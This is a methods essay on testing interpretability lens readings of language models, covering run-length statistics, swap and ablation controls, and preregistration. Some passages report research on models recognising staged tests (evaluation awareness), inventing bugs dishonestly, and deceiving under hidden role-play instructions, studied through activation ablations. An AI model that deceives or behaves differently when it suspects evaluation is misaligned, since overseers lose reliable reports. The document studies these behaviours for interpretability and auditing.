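Only a run through all 25 layers is rare enough to pass at the 5% level. Two layers in a row would seem enough if one assumed independence, but that threshold gives a false run on 83% of prompts. Naming one position in advance helps far more than requiring a long run, since the chance of any hit at that position is only about 1%.

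Making the rule stricter is a poor remedy when the formula behind it is wrong. When Eklund and colleagues lowered the permitted error rate for clusters from 5% to 1%, false positives should have fallen to a fifth of their previous number, but they fell only to 69%. Similarly, in the table, going from two layers to four hardly changes the true error rate, while the rate calculated by assuming independence falls by a factor of more than 100,000.

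The figure of 0.9 is invented, and no single figure can describe a real model. Some words last for two layers and others for most of the network, so run lengths have the kind of long tail that made the brain imaging formula fail. Researchers should therefore measure how long runs get when the effect is absent. They can do this with the permutation test on the maximum, using run length instead of peak height. The researcher marks every cell where the average score of "France" differs by more than a set threshold between prompts that imply France and prompts that imply other countries. The longest run of marked layers at any position then has to be longer than 95% of the longest runs found after shuffling the labels. Any threshold keeps the error rate correct if it is chosen beforehand, but a high one is better for detecting strong, short signals and a low one for weak, long ones. An auditor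 with a single transcript can't shuffle labels, but can compare the transcript's longest run with the longest runs in at least 19 honest transcripts of the same kind and length.

### Real steps can be brief

A persistence rule can also discard true findings, because a model may use an intermediate result in only a few layers. In the Hugging Face article's spider example, "spiders" ranked first in the J-lens lists at three layers, so a rule requiring first place at four layers would have rejected it.

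Multi-step arithmetic is a clearer case. Gurnee and colleagues found that intermediate results became readable in separate bands of layers, in the order a person would compute them. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda counts this order as some of the best evidence that the lens finds real intermediate steps. However, Gurnee and colleagues read only a sample of layers, so the bands may be less sharply separated than they look. The bands are separate only because each number is replaced by the next. If every intermediate result had persisted to the last layer, the bands would have overlapped, though the order in which the results first appeared would still have been visible.

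For sequences like this, a better test is whether the order recurs on new problems. Suppose a calculation has three intermediate results that first become readable at three different layers. If the order were random, they would appear in the right order on one problem in six. The probability of seeing the right order on at least eight of ten problems would then be about 0.00002, even if each result were readable at only one layer.

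Persistence across token positions calls for separate caution because the J-lens favours directions whose effects stay steady from token to token. Ostrow and colleagues use this to explain why the lens so readily showed what Claude had to concentrate on while doing something else, since that target stays relevant at every token. A J-lens word that lasts for a whole sentence is therefore less surprising than it would be if the lens treated fast-changing and slow-changing information alike.

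They also propose a family of lenses that multiply the effect at each distance by a rotating factor before averaging. Setting the speed of rotation tunes the lens to information that changes at that speed. On their artificial sequences, these lenses picked out the variables the theory predicted, though the results come from one training run. A lens tuned to fast changes might reveal steps that the ordinary J-lens averages away, but nobody has yet shown this for a real intermediate word.

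### Run lengths and cell counts

Yan and colleagues use two measures that look like tests of persistence. The first, short-horizon layers, is the number of consecutive layers, counting down from the top of the network, at which the lens's first-ranked word matches the next word of the text, averaged over positions. On Qwen3-8B, the ordinary J-lens scored 0.94, so the match lasted just under one layer on average.

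This score measures how early the lens settles on the next word, so it can't detect an intermediate step that persists across layers but isn't output. If "France" ranks first at twelve middle layers and the next word, "Paris", ranks first only at the last layer, the score is 1. The next word is taken from the text, so the score is zero wherever the model predicts a different word, even if the lens readings were steady.

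The second measure, intermediate-concept recall, counts the cells whose top ten contains a token of the known intermediate word. It is a plain count, although the authors call it a rate, and longer prompts have more cells to count. The ordinary J-lens averaged 16.6 cells on two-step questions, 4.7 on word associations and 40.1 on multilingual prompts. The 16.6 could mean one run of about 16 layers at a single position or 16 unconnected cells, which would be very different amounts of evidence.

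Both measures work for their intended purpose of comparing versions of a lens on the same prompts, but they lack a null for testing whether a word is really there. Yan and colleagues report no counts for control words and no intervals. Chance alone would produce almost no hits for a single word on such short prompts, but association could produce many. If "Italy" appeared in 12 cells on the champagne prompt, 16 for "France" would mean little. Counting the cells for a matched country on the same prompts would make the measure a usable test.

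### Present in at least g of s

Rewording the prompt or testing another model gives better evidence of persistence than reading more layers, because the readings are freer to differ. The usual summaries still don't show how consistent those readings are. An average effect over five models can come entirely from one of them. Counting the models with a p-value below 0.05 can also mislead, because about one in twenty will pass by chance even if no model has the effect.

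Dey, Vesely and Dickhaus (2026), in *Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging*, describe tests designed for this question, which brain imaging researchers have used since 2005. Suppose there are s models and the claim is that the effect is present in at least g of them. The null hypothesis is that it is present in at most g − 1. Those g − 1 real effects could account for the smallest p-values, so the test throws those away and asks whether the rest are still too small for chance. Fisher's method combines the remaining s − g + 1 p-values by adding their logarithms:

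X = −2 × (ln p(g) + ln p(g+1) + … + ln p(s))

Here p(1) is the smallest p-value and p(s) is the largest. If the remaining effects are absent and the p-values are independent, X follows a chi-square distribution with 2(s − g + 1) degrees of freedom.

Suppose we test in five models whether "France" ranks higher on prompts that imply France, and get p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.60.

| Claim | p-values combined | Result |
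|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | all five | 0.000007 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.004, 0.01, 0.03, 0.60 | 0.0004 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.60 | 0.008 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.03, 0.60 | 0.09 |
| All 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Four of the five models pass individually at the 5% level, but the data support a claim about only three. The researcher can work down the table and stop at the first failure without further correction, because a claim for four models implies the claims for three, two and one. There is no rule for choosing g, so reporting the highest value that passes is more informative than picking one in advance.

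Lens studies can easily violate independence. If a study runs all five models on the same 40 prompts, those prompts may happen to make an effect appear in all five at once. The researcher can give each model its own prompts, or use a stricter version of the test that multiplies p(g) by s − g + 1 and is valid under any dependence. For three of five, that gives 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, which still passes. These tests can also be too cautious when a study covers thousands of locations and few have any effect. Two of the three methods Dey and colleagues compare reduce this problem by first setting aside the locations with large combined p-values.

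Rewording a prompt many times will not remove an error that all the versions share. Eklund and colleagues found a similar problem in brain scans from Oulu, where signals from large veins happened to match the made-up task in many people. Even the permutation test produced too many false positives when applied to a single group. Comparisons between two groups did not have this problem, because the veins affected both groups and their effects cancelled out. A word that ranks high regardless of the prompt is the same kind of shared error, and the remedy is also a comparison, in this case with prompts that lack the concept.

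### Replication on Qwen

The most informative replication so far on a different model is in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 texts of 128 tokens and wrote their own versions of Anthropic's six prompt sets, at a difficulty Qwen could manage. They measured how highly the lens ranked the intermediate word and how much the answer changed when they swapped that word's direction for another.

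| Prompts | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Associations | Poor scores, judged a success after inspection of examples |
| Two-step facts | Weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

That makes two clear successes, two unclear results and two failures. The verdict on associations may well be right, because their prompts accepted only one correct word where several would have made sense. But they reached it after seeing the scores, so it doesn't belong in a strict count. In other experiments they repeated from the original paper, swapping directions had a weak positive effect on the model's reports of what it was thinking of, and telling the model what to think about was moderately successful at changing the readings.

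The researchers suggest that the two failures may come from their own mistakes or from a weaker model, but their results don't distinguish these explanations from a third, that the method doesn't generalise. The arithmetic failure matters most because the ordered bands of layers are such strong evidence in Claude. They remain good evidence about Claude, but there is no basis yet for expecting the same bands in other models.

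Their measure of readings, the harmonic mean of the intermediate word's rank, is also a poor guide to consistency across prompts because it gives most weight to the best ranks. If the word ranks first on half the prompts and 1,000th on the other half, the harmonic mean is about 2, the same as if it ranked second on every prompt. Publishing the share of prompts where the word ranks in the top ten would show which case is closer to the truth.

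### Differences between model families

Older work with the logit lens gives a reason to expect such differences. DoLa is meant to make a model more truthful by comparing the final layer's word probabilities with those read from an earlier layer with the logit lens. It favours words whose probability rises between the two layers, on the theory that factual knowledge builds up gradually. Its inventors tested it on the first generation of Llama models.

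Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested the method on ten models from seven families. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama model and from 23% to 26% in Pythia. It stayed the same in five models and fell in three, including a drop from 44% to 39% in the largest Qwen model. They chose the best settings for each model using the same test, which could only have raised the method's scores.

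They attribute the failure to the readings themselves. In the models they plotted, the right and wrong answers both have very low probability in early layers and then rise sharply at the same layer, so the earlier layer doesn't help distinguish them. Their study covers neither the J-lens nor unspoken intermediate words, and a method can fail at steering even if its readings are accurate. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a range of layers chosen in one model has the same role in another.

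*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) finds more agreement across nine models that process both images and text, three each from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. In all nine, the J-lens rarely shows the model's final word in early layers and begins to do so mainly within a middle range the study calls the workspace. However, the study sets the boundaries of that range partly from the readings, so some of the match is circular. A late rise is also expected for the word the model is about to produce. The changes in geometry at the start of the range are less consistent, and are sharper in Qwen and DeepSeek than in Gemma.

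### Agreement between lenses

When a word appears with two lenses, the second reading adds less evidence the more the lenses have in common. Refitting the same lens is therefore the weakest check. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* compares its own J-lens for Qwen3.5-4B with a published one and finds an average cosine similarity of 0.998 across 12 words. Both lenses used the same recipe, so the match confirms that the code is right but doesn't show how much a different kind of text would change the lens. A wrong result can also survive refitting, and the poor scores on GPT-2 persisted after refitting, whatever their cause.

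Different lens types share the output matrix, so a word with an unusually long row in that matrix can rank higher in all of them. In the last layers, J approaches the identity matrix and the J-lens approaches the logit lens, so the two necessarily give similar results.

In the middle layers, where the average cosine between the two lenses' directions for a word reached about 0.7 in Claude, agreement is stronger evidence, but still weaker than it seems. Suppose that scores follow normal distributions and that a word's scores under the two lenses have a correlation of 0.7. A word that reaches four standard deviations by chance with one lens then has about a 10% chance of being in the other's top ten, out of 100,000 words. If the lenses were unrelated, the chance would be 0.01%. Requiring both lenses to agree is therefore worthwhile, but it would remove only about nine in ten of these chance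 results, compared with 9,999 in 10,000 if the lenses were independent.

The same caution applies to the tool that translates activations into sentences, which Gurnee and colleagues used to check J-lens evidence that a model suspected it was being tested. Nanda thinks agreement between the two tools somewhat supports both, but expects them to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's word vectors.

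A lens finding has stronger support when a method that doesn't use the output matrix agrees with it. For the arithmetic problems, Gurnee and colleagues also estimated a direction for each number from differences between average activations, and found the intermediate results in the same bands of layers as with the lens. A bias in the output matrix could not have produced this match, but both methods would still detect a number that the model represents but doesn't use.

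## What interventions on activations add

To find out whether a model uses a number it represents, a researcher can replace the number in the activations and see whether the answer changes to match. Interventions like this are the best answer to statistical doubts about lens readings, and brain imaging researchers can rarely do anything similar. If "France" had appeared in the lens reading for the champagne prompt by chance, replacing it with "China" should rarely make the model answer "Beijing".

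### How a swap works

A swap exchanges the amounts of two words in an activation and leaves the rest alone. Let v_s be the lens direction of the word to take out and v_t the direction of the word to put in. The steps are:

1. Place the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V.
2. Find the two weights c = (c_s, c_t) that bring Vc as close as possible to the activation h.
3. Exchange the weights, so that σ(c) = (c_t, c_s), and add the difference to the activation: h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).
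4. Let the remaining layers run as usual.

Suppose the direction for "France" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "China" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation h is (5.6, 0.8, 3). The weights in h are 5 for "France" and 1 for "China". Exchanging them gives (4, 4, 3). The third number stays the same because both directions have a zero in that position.

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler form:

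h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The swap therefore does little when the activation contains hardly more of the old word than of the new one. In Gurnee and colleagues' 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, most failures likewise involved words that were only weakly present beforehand. So a failed swap is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

Researchers also use three simpler interventions. Steering adds a multiple of one direction to the activation, and ablation removes the activation's component along a direction. Clamping holds chosen weights at their values from an unmodified run, regardless of what the other layers write.

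### Changing what the model names

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the item that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had thought of, such as a sport, with one that wasn't among the model's ten most likely answers. They made the swap at every token position. Swaps using plain J-lens directions put the new item in the top five in 88% of trials, compared with 59% for the J-lens part of the concept vectors and 5% for the rest of those vectors at the same size.

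They then repeated the swap of the remainder while clamping the relevant J-lens weights at every position and layer, and the success rate fell to zero. They concluded that the remainder had worked only when later layers turned it back into J-lens directions. However, clamping also keeps the original item in place, so the swap may have failed because the original item overpowered the new one, rather than because clamping blocked that conversion.

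These results support the use claim that, in naming, the model's word depends much more on the J-lens directions in the concept vector than on the rest of the vector. But the J-lens direction for "rugby" is by definition the change that, on average, makes the model more likely to write "rugby". If the model writes "rugby" when that direction is added, this mostly confirms that the average holds on new prompts. The comparison at equal size has the same bias, because the 59% comes from directions chosen for their effect on words.

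Nanda raises a similar objection to experiments that suppress signs of evaluation awareness and then sample the model's responses. The intervention may only stop the model from writing certain words, which then changes the rest of the response. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed a feature that the J-lens associates with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", the model called the staged email scenario a test in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28. The model may have become less suspicious, or only less likely to write about its suspicion.

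Adding a J-lens direction to a model's activations doesn't make the model say the corresponding word everywhere. When the researchers added the direction for "lightning" to the activations on a user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought, it named lightning at the point where it had to identify the thought, but not earlier in its response.

### Changing a later inference

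A swap gives stronger evidence when it changes an answer that the model has to work out from the inserted word. On the prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". If the swap had simply pushed the output towards "ant", the model would have answered "ant". Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap made the answer that fits the inserted word the top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

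An arithmetic example makes a fixed association between words even less plausible. Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by way of 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the top answer to 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). A direct link from "63" to one answer can't explain both results. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition without using the J-lens directions for 4 and 17.

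Gurnee and colleagues also built directions for intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Swapping only the part of these directions that J-lens words can reproduce changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, or 6% with clamping, which holds the original concept in place. The remainder therefore matters more for reasoning than the 5% in the naming experiment suggests, at least without clamping.

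On Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues found that logit lens directions were better for changing the output word, and J-lens directions were better for changing an inference. Adding the logit lens direction for a capital such as "Tokyo" at the last token made that capital the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layer 7 on, while the J-lens direction did so only from layer 28. But when they swapped one country for another at the country's own token, the J-lens directions produced the new capital for 73% of pairs at their best layer, where the logit lens directions did so for only 2%. This counts against the idea that J-lens swaps work only by pushing the output towards a word.

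The position of a swap can matter just as much. On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" is readable both at "Dallas" and at the last token. Across 40 pairs of American cities, swapping the state at the city's token gave the new state's capital in 92% of pairs, while swapping it at the last token did so in at most 8% at any layer. On the Dallas question, the last-token swap made the model answer "California" instead of California's capital, "Sacramento", so it changed the word without changing the inference.

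*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports a related result for models that read images, using 40 questions that show a flag and ask for the country's capital. Editing only the country could redirect the final answer, and editing the capital as well gave better control. Editing only the country is the better test of reasoning, because the combined edit also supplies the next step, the capital.

### France and Paris

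Even a changed inference can mislead if the intermediate word and the answer have related directions, as in the rival "Frenchness" account of the champagne prompt. On that account, the direction for "Paris" would be the direction for "France" plus some vector k, and "Beijing" would be "China" plus the same k. Subtracting one capital from the other gives

v_Beijing − v_Paris = (v_China + k) − (v_France + k) = v_China − v_France

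By the simpler form of the swap, replacing "France" with "China" would push the activation along the same line as replacing "Paris" with "Beijing". If the two directions in each pair are equally long, the size of the push would match too, because in that case

c_s − c_t = 2h · (v_s − v_t) / ‖v_s − v_t‖²

and this depends only on the difference between the directions. The country swap would just be the capital swap under another name, and both should work equally well at every layer.

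Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers. The intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. In the middle layers, it also worked better than the answer swap. This counts against a simpler explanation that Nanda also considers, in which the directions for "France" and "Paris" are merely similar, so that swapping the country is a weak way of swapping the capital. A weak version of the answer swap shouldn't work better than the answer swap itself.

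This is good evidence that Claude often computes the intermediate step first. But the comparison covers only successful trials, and a median over many questions doesn't rule out the rival account for any particular pair. The Qwen replication gives some reason to take that account seriously. A researcher making a claim about France and Paris should run both swaps on that question, layer by layer.

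### Control directions in Minerva-7B

Changing an activation can alter a model's answer just by disturbing the model, so researchers need to compare the effect of a lens direction with the effects of other directions. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, made this comparison in Minerva-7B, a language model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English. They worded prompts about 25 facts in five ways, each of which introduced a falsehood, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model accepted the falsehood on 29 of the 125 prompts. On 25 of those 29, the true name was in the J-lens top ten in at least one layer from 19 to 29.

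For these 25 prompts, they ablated the false name's direction at every position in those layers and let the model answer again. They then repeated this with three control directions.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 of 25 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |

The exact p-value against the random direction is 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The ablation also made three answers worse. Two people judged the answers for the false name and the random direction without knowing which was which. An automatic text check, which tends to overcount corrections, found none for the other two. The result may not apply to falsehoods in general, because 18 of the 25 prompts used the same framing, a question that presupposes the falsehood.

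The random direction is a weaker control than it seems, because ablation removes only the part of an activation that lies along the chosen direction. For a random direction in Minerva's 4,096 dimensions, that part is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, and ablating the false name's direction probably removed more. The control with the true name partly addresses this concern, because it changed 12 answers without correcting any, but ablating the false name's direction changed about twice as many. Zahedi and colleagues made their random edits exactly as large as their J-lens swaps, and these random edits did not produce the new capital for any country pair.

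None of these controls tests whether the model gave the true name only because it could no longer write the false one. On 116 prompts that the model already answered correctly, ablating the true name's direction removed that name from 99 answers, while ablating a random direction removed it from 3. Ablation can therefore prevent the model from writing a name in most cases, and when the false name was ablated, the true name may have been the next most likely. A researcher could check this by banning the false name from the output without changing the activations. If that corrected as many answers, the ablation would be poor evidence about what the model had represented.

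Davide and Collovà also used both lenses to look for the true name in the 29 wrong answers. They found it in 25 with the J-lens and 21 with the logit lens. All four disagreements favoured the J-lens, but the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, and reaching the 5% level would take at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. By the automatic check, the true name returned in 13 cases when they ablated the J-lens directions and in 12 when they ablated the logit-lens directions. The two lenses may differ less here than on Gemma because the study intervened mostly in late layers, where their directions are more alike.

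In one study, a linear probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but ablating the probe's direction produced no corrections. The study presents this as proof that readable information need not control the output. The principle is sound, but the direction was ablated in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 61%, so the result doesn't show what ablating it at layer 10 would do.

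### Trying many strengths and layers

Interventions bring back the problems of selection and multiple comparisons, because the researcher can vary the strength, layer, position, target word and prompt. Suppose a meaningless edit gives the predicted answer 1% of the time, and a researcher tries ten strengths at each of 25 layers. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 250 settings works would be

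1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Similar settings tend to give similar results, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, one setting that works on one prompt is weak evidence. A random direction needs to go through the same search, and its best setting should be counted too.

The strength of an intervention can have a large effect on the result. Doubling it raised the number of successful swaps from 76 to 101 of the 192 trials that Gurnee and colleagues ran. In their experiments with implanted thoughts, they report each type of direction at its most effective strength. This is reasonable for comparing the types, since they chose from the same strengths for each, but it exaggerates how well any of them would work at a strength fixed in advance.

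Some studies limit this freedom. Zahedi and colleagues chose the best layer on half their pairs and scored the other half, which changed the success rates by at most five percentage points. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* measures how strongly a concept is present in an unedited prompt and inserts that amount, so the researchers can't adjust the strength to get a better result. It also tests deletion and insertion separately, which shows whether an effect comes from losing the old concept or gaining the new one.

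Reporting results for only one kind of concept can also mislead. At normal strength, swaps of number words failed in all 48 trials in Claude, although swaps of countries nearly always worked. Wang and Reid also found no successes in 48 trials with numbers on either of their looped models. The country results alone would have made the method look far more general than it is.

### Inserted directions and natural readings

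A well-controlled swap shows what later layers do with an inserted direction, but the model may reach its answer by another route without the swap. In Gemma, for American cities, the state usually appears at the last token in an earlier layer than the capital, as expected if the model first finds the state and then its capital. For cities elsewhere, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of items, which fits a memorised link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's token gave the new capital in 98% of those pairs. The swap added four times as much of the new country as it removed of the old one, so it may have overridden a shortcut that the model normally takes.

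The same problem arises in safety audits. Suppose an auditor adds the "panic" direction to an honest kernel session and the model starts inventing bugs. That result would show that the direction can cause dishonesty, but "panic" in the original transcript could still have referred to a kernel panic.

Ablating the directions of words that the model represents without prompting is a closer test. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted, then tested it without interruptions. On reports about invented software bugs, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the directions of 176 ethics and reflection words that had become more prominent after training raised the score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model's score at 0.25.

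On a second test, in which the model played roles with hidden instructions to deceive, ablating 63 such directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23. But it also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so more than half of the increase could be a general effect of ablating those directions. The first test is better evidence that the trained model was using what the lens showed, but the researchers ablated 176 directions at once in that test, so the result can't establish what any one word meant in a particular cell.

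## From an exploratory reading to a tested claim

To turn a reading such as "France" on the champagne prompt into a tested claim, a researcher can use one set of questions to decide what to test and a second set to test it. The study below and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

### An invented study of two-step questions

The researcher writes 300 two-step questions, each with a different intermediate word, and puts 200 of them aside. On the other 100, anything goes. The researcher scans grids, tries all three lenses, moves the layer band and changes the cut-off. The best combination shows the intermediate word on 51 of the 100 questions and a comparison word on 24, a gap of 27 percentage points. The researcher then writes a plan and stops changing it:

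1. Use the existing J-lens matrix and read the last token of each question in layers 15 to 25 of 34.
2. Count a hit if the word is in the top ten at any of those layers. Ignore synonyms and other spellings.
3. Give each question a control word by shuffling the intermediate words within a category, such as countries or animals.
4. Before running the lens, drop any question that the model answers wrongly and replace it from a reserve.
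5. Compare the hits with a two-sided exact paired test at the 5% level, and report the difference with a 95% interval.

The shuffle uses every word once as an intermediate word and once as a control, so a country name that ranks high on every prompt adds equally to both counts.

On the 200 new questions, the intermediate word appears in 80 and the control word in 50.

| | Control word appears | Control word absent | Total |
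|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate word appears | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Intermediate word absent | 15 | 105 | 120 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The exact paired test, also known as McNemar's test, uses only the 60 questions where one word appears without the other. If the null hypothesis is true, each of these is as likely to favour the control as the intermediate word, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 is

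p = 2 × [C(60, 0) + C(60, 1) + … + C(60, 15)] / 2⁶⁰ ≈ 0.00013

where C(60, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of 60. The effect size is the difference between the two hit rates, with its 95% interval:

(45 − 15)/200 ± 1.96 × √(60 − 30²/200) / 200 = 0.15 ± 0.073

The gap is 15 percentage points, with an interval from about 8 to 22. The exploratory gap of 27 points lies above this interval, as expected after picking the best of many combinations. The test could easily have missed a smaller effect. If the true gap were 10 points and the share of split pairs were the same, a test with 200 questions would give a significant result only about two-thirds of the time.

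Anyone can confirm the readout claim on the 80 questions by looking at the readouts. The test supports a content claim that, for two-step questions in general, the activations contain information linking a question to its own intermediate word, not just to words of that kind.

That claim is about an average, and it provides little support for any single reading. The intermediate word is in the top ten 40% of the time and the control word 25% of the time, so finding a word there multiplies the odds that it is the intermediate word by only 1.6. If a researcher thought "France" was equally likely to be the intermediate word or a comparable one, finding it in the top ten would raise the probability that it is the intermediate word from 50% to 62%, despite the tiny p-value.

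The study can't tell a reasoning step from an association either. To test for association, the researcher needs a second version of each question that keeps the clue but doesn't require the country, such as one about the colour of champagne. The same paired test can compare the two versions. To test whether the model uses the intermediate word, the researcher needs to swap that word for another and compare the effect with that of control directions of the same size. The researcher can plan all three tests in a fixed order and stop at the first non-significant result. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% without further correction, because the researcher has to reject the first true null hypothesis before making any other false positive.

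### Keeping to the plan

A private plan is easy to change, so many researchers preregister, which means publicly depositing a dated plan before they look at the data. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of what neural networks learn about fluids, went further. In two of its experiments, the program that loaded the test data would not open them unless the researchers had committed the plan and left it unmodified. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of every network they planned to score, so nobody could substitute a better one unnoticed.

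The researchers tagged every result in that study as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. A confirmatory result came from a rule they fixed in advance and applied once to sealed data. An exploratory result came from data they were free to search. A post hoc result came from an analysis they chose after seeing the results it concerns, even if it used the sealed data. Lens researchers are most likely to need the post hoc tag, because they will always find something new to look at in 200 test questions.

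Researchers sometimes have to change their plans. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), which studies how models decide to refuse requests, keeps a public record of dated amendments, and the researchers committed each one before rerunning the analysis it affected. For *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification* (2026), the researchers planned to measure how much personal data a system leaked after a safety filter, but never did. They instead analysed the model's output before the filter, using the exact paired test described above, and limit their negative conclusion to that output.

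Such openness is unusual. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from articles that had earned a journal's preregistration badge. Two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a similar check of clinical trials, in which only 13% reported outcomes fully consistent with their registrations. Plans can also be too vague for readers to tell whether researchers followed them. *A systematic review of fMRI neurofeedback reporting and effects in clinical populations* covers 62 studies in which patients learned to control their own brain signals. Ten were preregistered, but none of those included a detailed statistical plan.

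A preregistration is weak evidence until somebody compares it with the paper. Lens researchers can make that comparison easy by preregistering their whole plan as a script, which others can run to check whether it produces the published numbers.

### Seventy analyses of one dataset

A frozen plan stops a researcher from picking the most favourable analysis, but a different researcher might have frozen a different plan. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters in brain imaging. They gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team used its usual methods to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, corrected for searching the whole brain, and answered yes or no to each hypothesis. No two teams analysed the data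 in the same way.

For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams found a significant effect. For three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. For each of the nine hypotheses, at least four teams found a significant effect, so a journal that printed only positive findings could have printed support for all of them.

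The maps behind these answers agreed much better than the answers did. In the largest group of similar results, the unthresholded maps had average correlations of 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. The teams had used different thresholds and definitions of each region, but applying the same ones to all the maps left about as much disagreement as before. Smoother maps were more likely to give a yes, though smoothness explained only a small part of the variation. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to the main group's. Four of these teams had set up their models incorrectly, which mixed the general response to doing the task into the response to the size of a possible gain.

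On average, less than a third of the teams reported a significant effect. Researchers in the field had overestimated this share. In betting markets on the results, team members predicted an average of 60% and outsiders predicted 69%.

A lens researcher can get some of the benefit of 70 teams by running many reasonable analyses alone. Three lenses, three cut-offs and two layer bands make 18 versions of the invented study, and one table can show all 18 results. But they all use the same questions, so their agreement is worth less than it appears. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, give methods for combining such results. If K analyses have z-scores with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the simplest of their methods reduces to

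Z = average z-score / √[(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K]

Suppose each of the 18 versions gives a z-score of 1.5, which isn't significant at the two-sided 5% level. Treating them as independent would give a combined score of 6.4, which is highly significant. With a correlation of 0.8, the combined score is 1.7, which still isn't significant. The formula also assumes that every version is a suitable way to answer the question, so it doesn't protect against mistakes like those of the four teams.

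### Evidence that the remedies help

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend preregistration and sharing data, code and unthresholded maps. They acknowledge that these measures would not have made the 70 teams agree, but would let others see how much the choice of analysis matters.

The evidence is best for Registered Reports, the strictest form of preregistration. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, the journal reviews the plan before any data exist and promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. The main result was negative in 56% of the Registered Reports and 4% of the others. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*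 describes another comparison, in which 353 researchers judged Registered Reports more rigorous than similar ordinary papers and no less novel.

Some of the gap between 56% and 4% could arise because researchers choose which studies to register, and those who expect a negative result have more reason to want guaranteed publication. A similar gap in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, is harder to explain this way. Across 60 papers from the field, *Registered reports* finds significant results in 28.4% of the tests in ordinary papers and 8.4% of those in registered ones. If psychic powers don't exist, every null hypothesis is true and about 5% of tests should be significant. The 95% interval for registered papers, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes that figure, while the interval for ordinary papers starts at 21.5%. For anyone who doubts psychic powers, the field therefore serves as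 a null model, and preregistration brings its error rate close to the expected 5%.

Interpretability researchers have begun to publish preregistered results that contradict their own predictions. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of features in Google's Gemma, reports an effect in the opposite direction from the preregistered prediction. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls for AI conferences and journals to require preregistration. It also cites a survey in which researchers recommended the practice on balance but reported more stress and longer projects.

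Lefort-Besnard and colleagues could test their methods on real disagreements because 55 of the teams' maps were available and complete enough to use. This shows that sharing results lets others learn more from a study, but not that researchers who share make fewer errors.

Brain images usually show only the places that pass the threshold and leave the rest blank. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) use the 70 teams' maps to argue for outlining those places and letting weaker results fade. With blank areas, the maps of nine of the teams look quite different. With fading, most of the nine show a similar pattern at different strengths. In another example, removing one person from a group of about 47 could cut the number of significant clusters by 25% or raise it by 18%, while the faded maps hardly changed.

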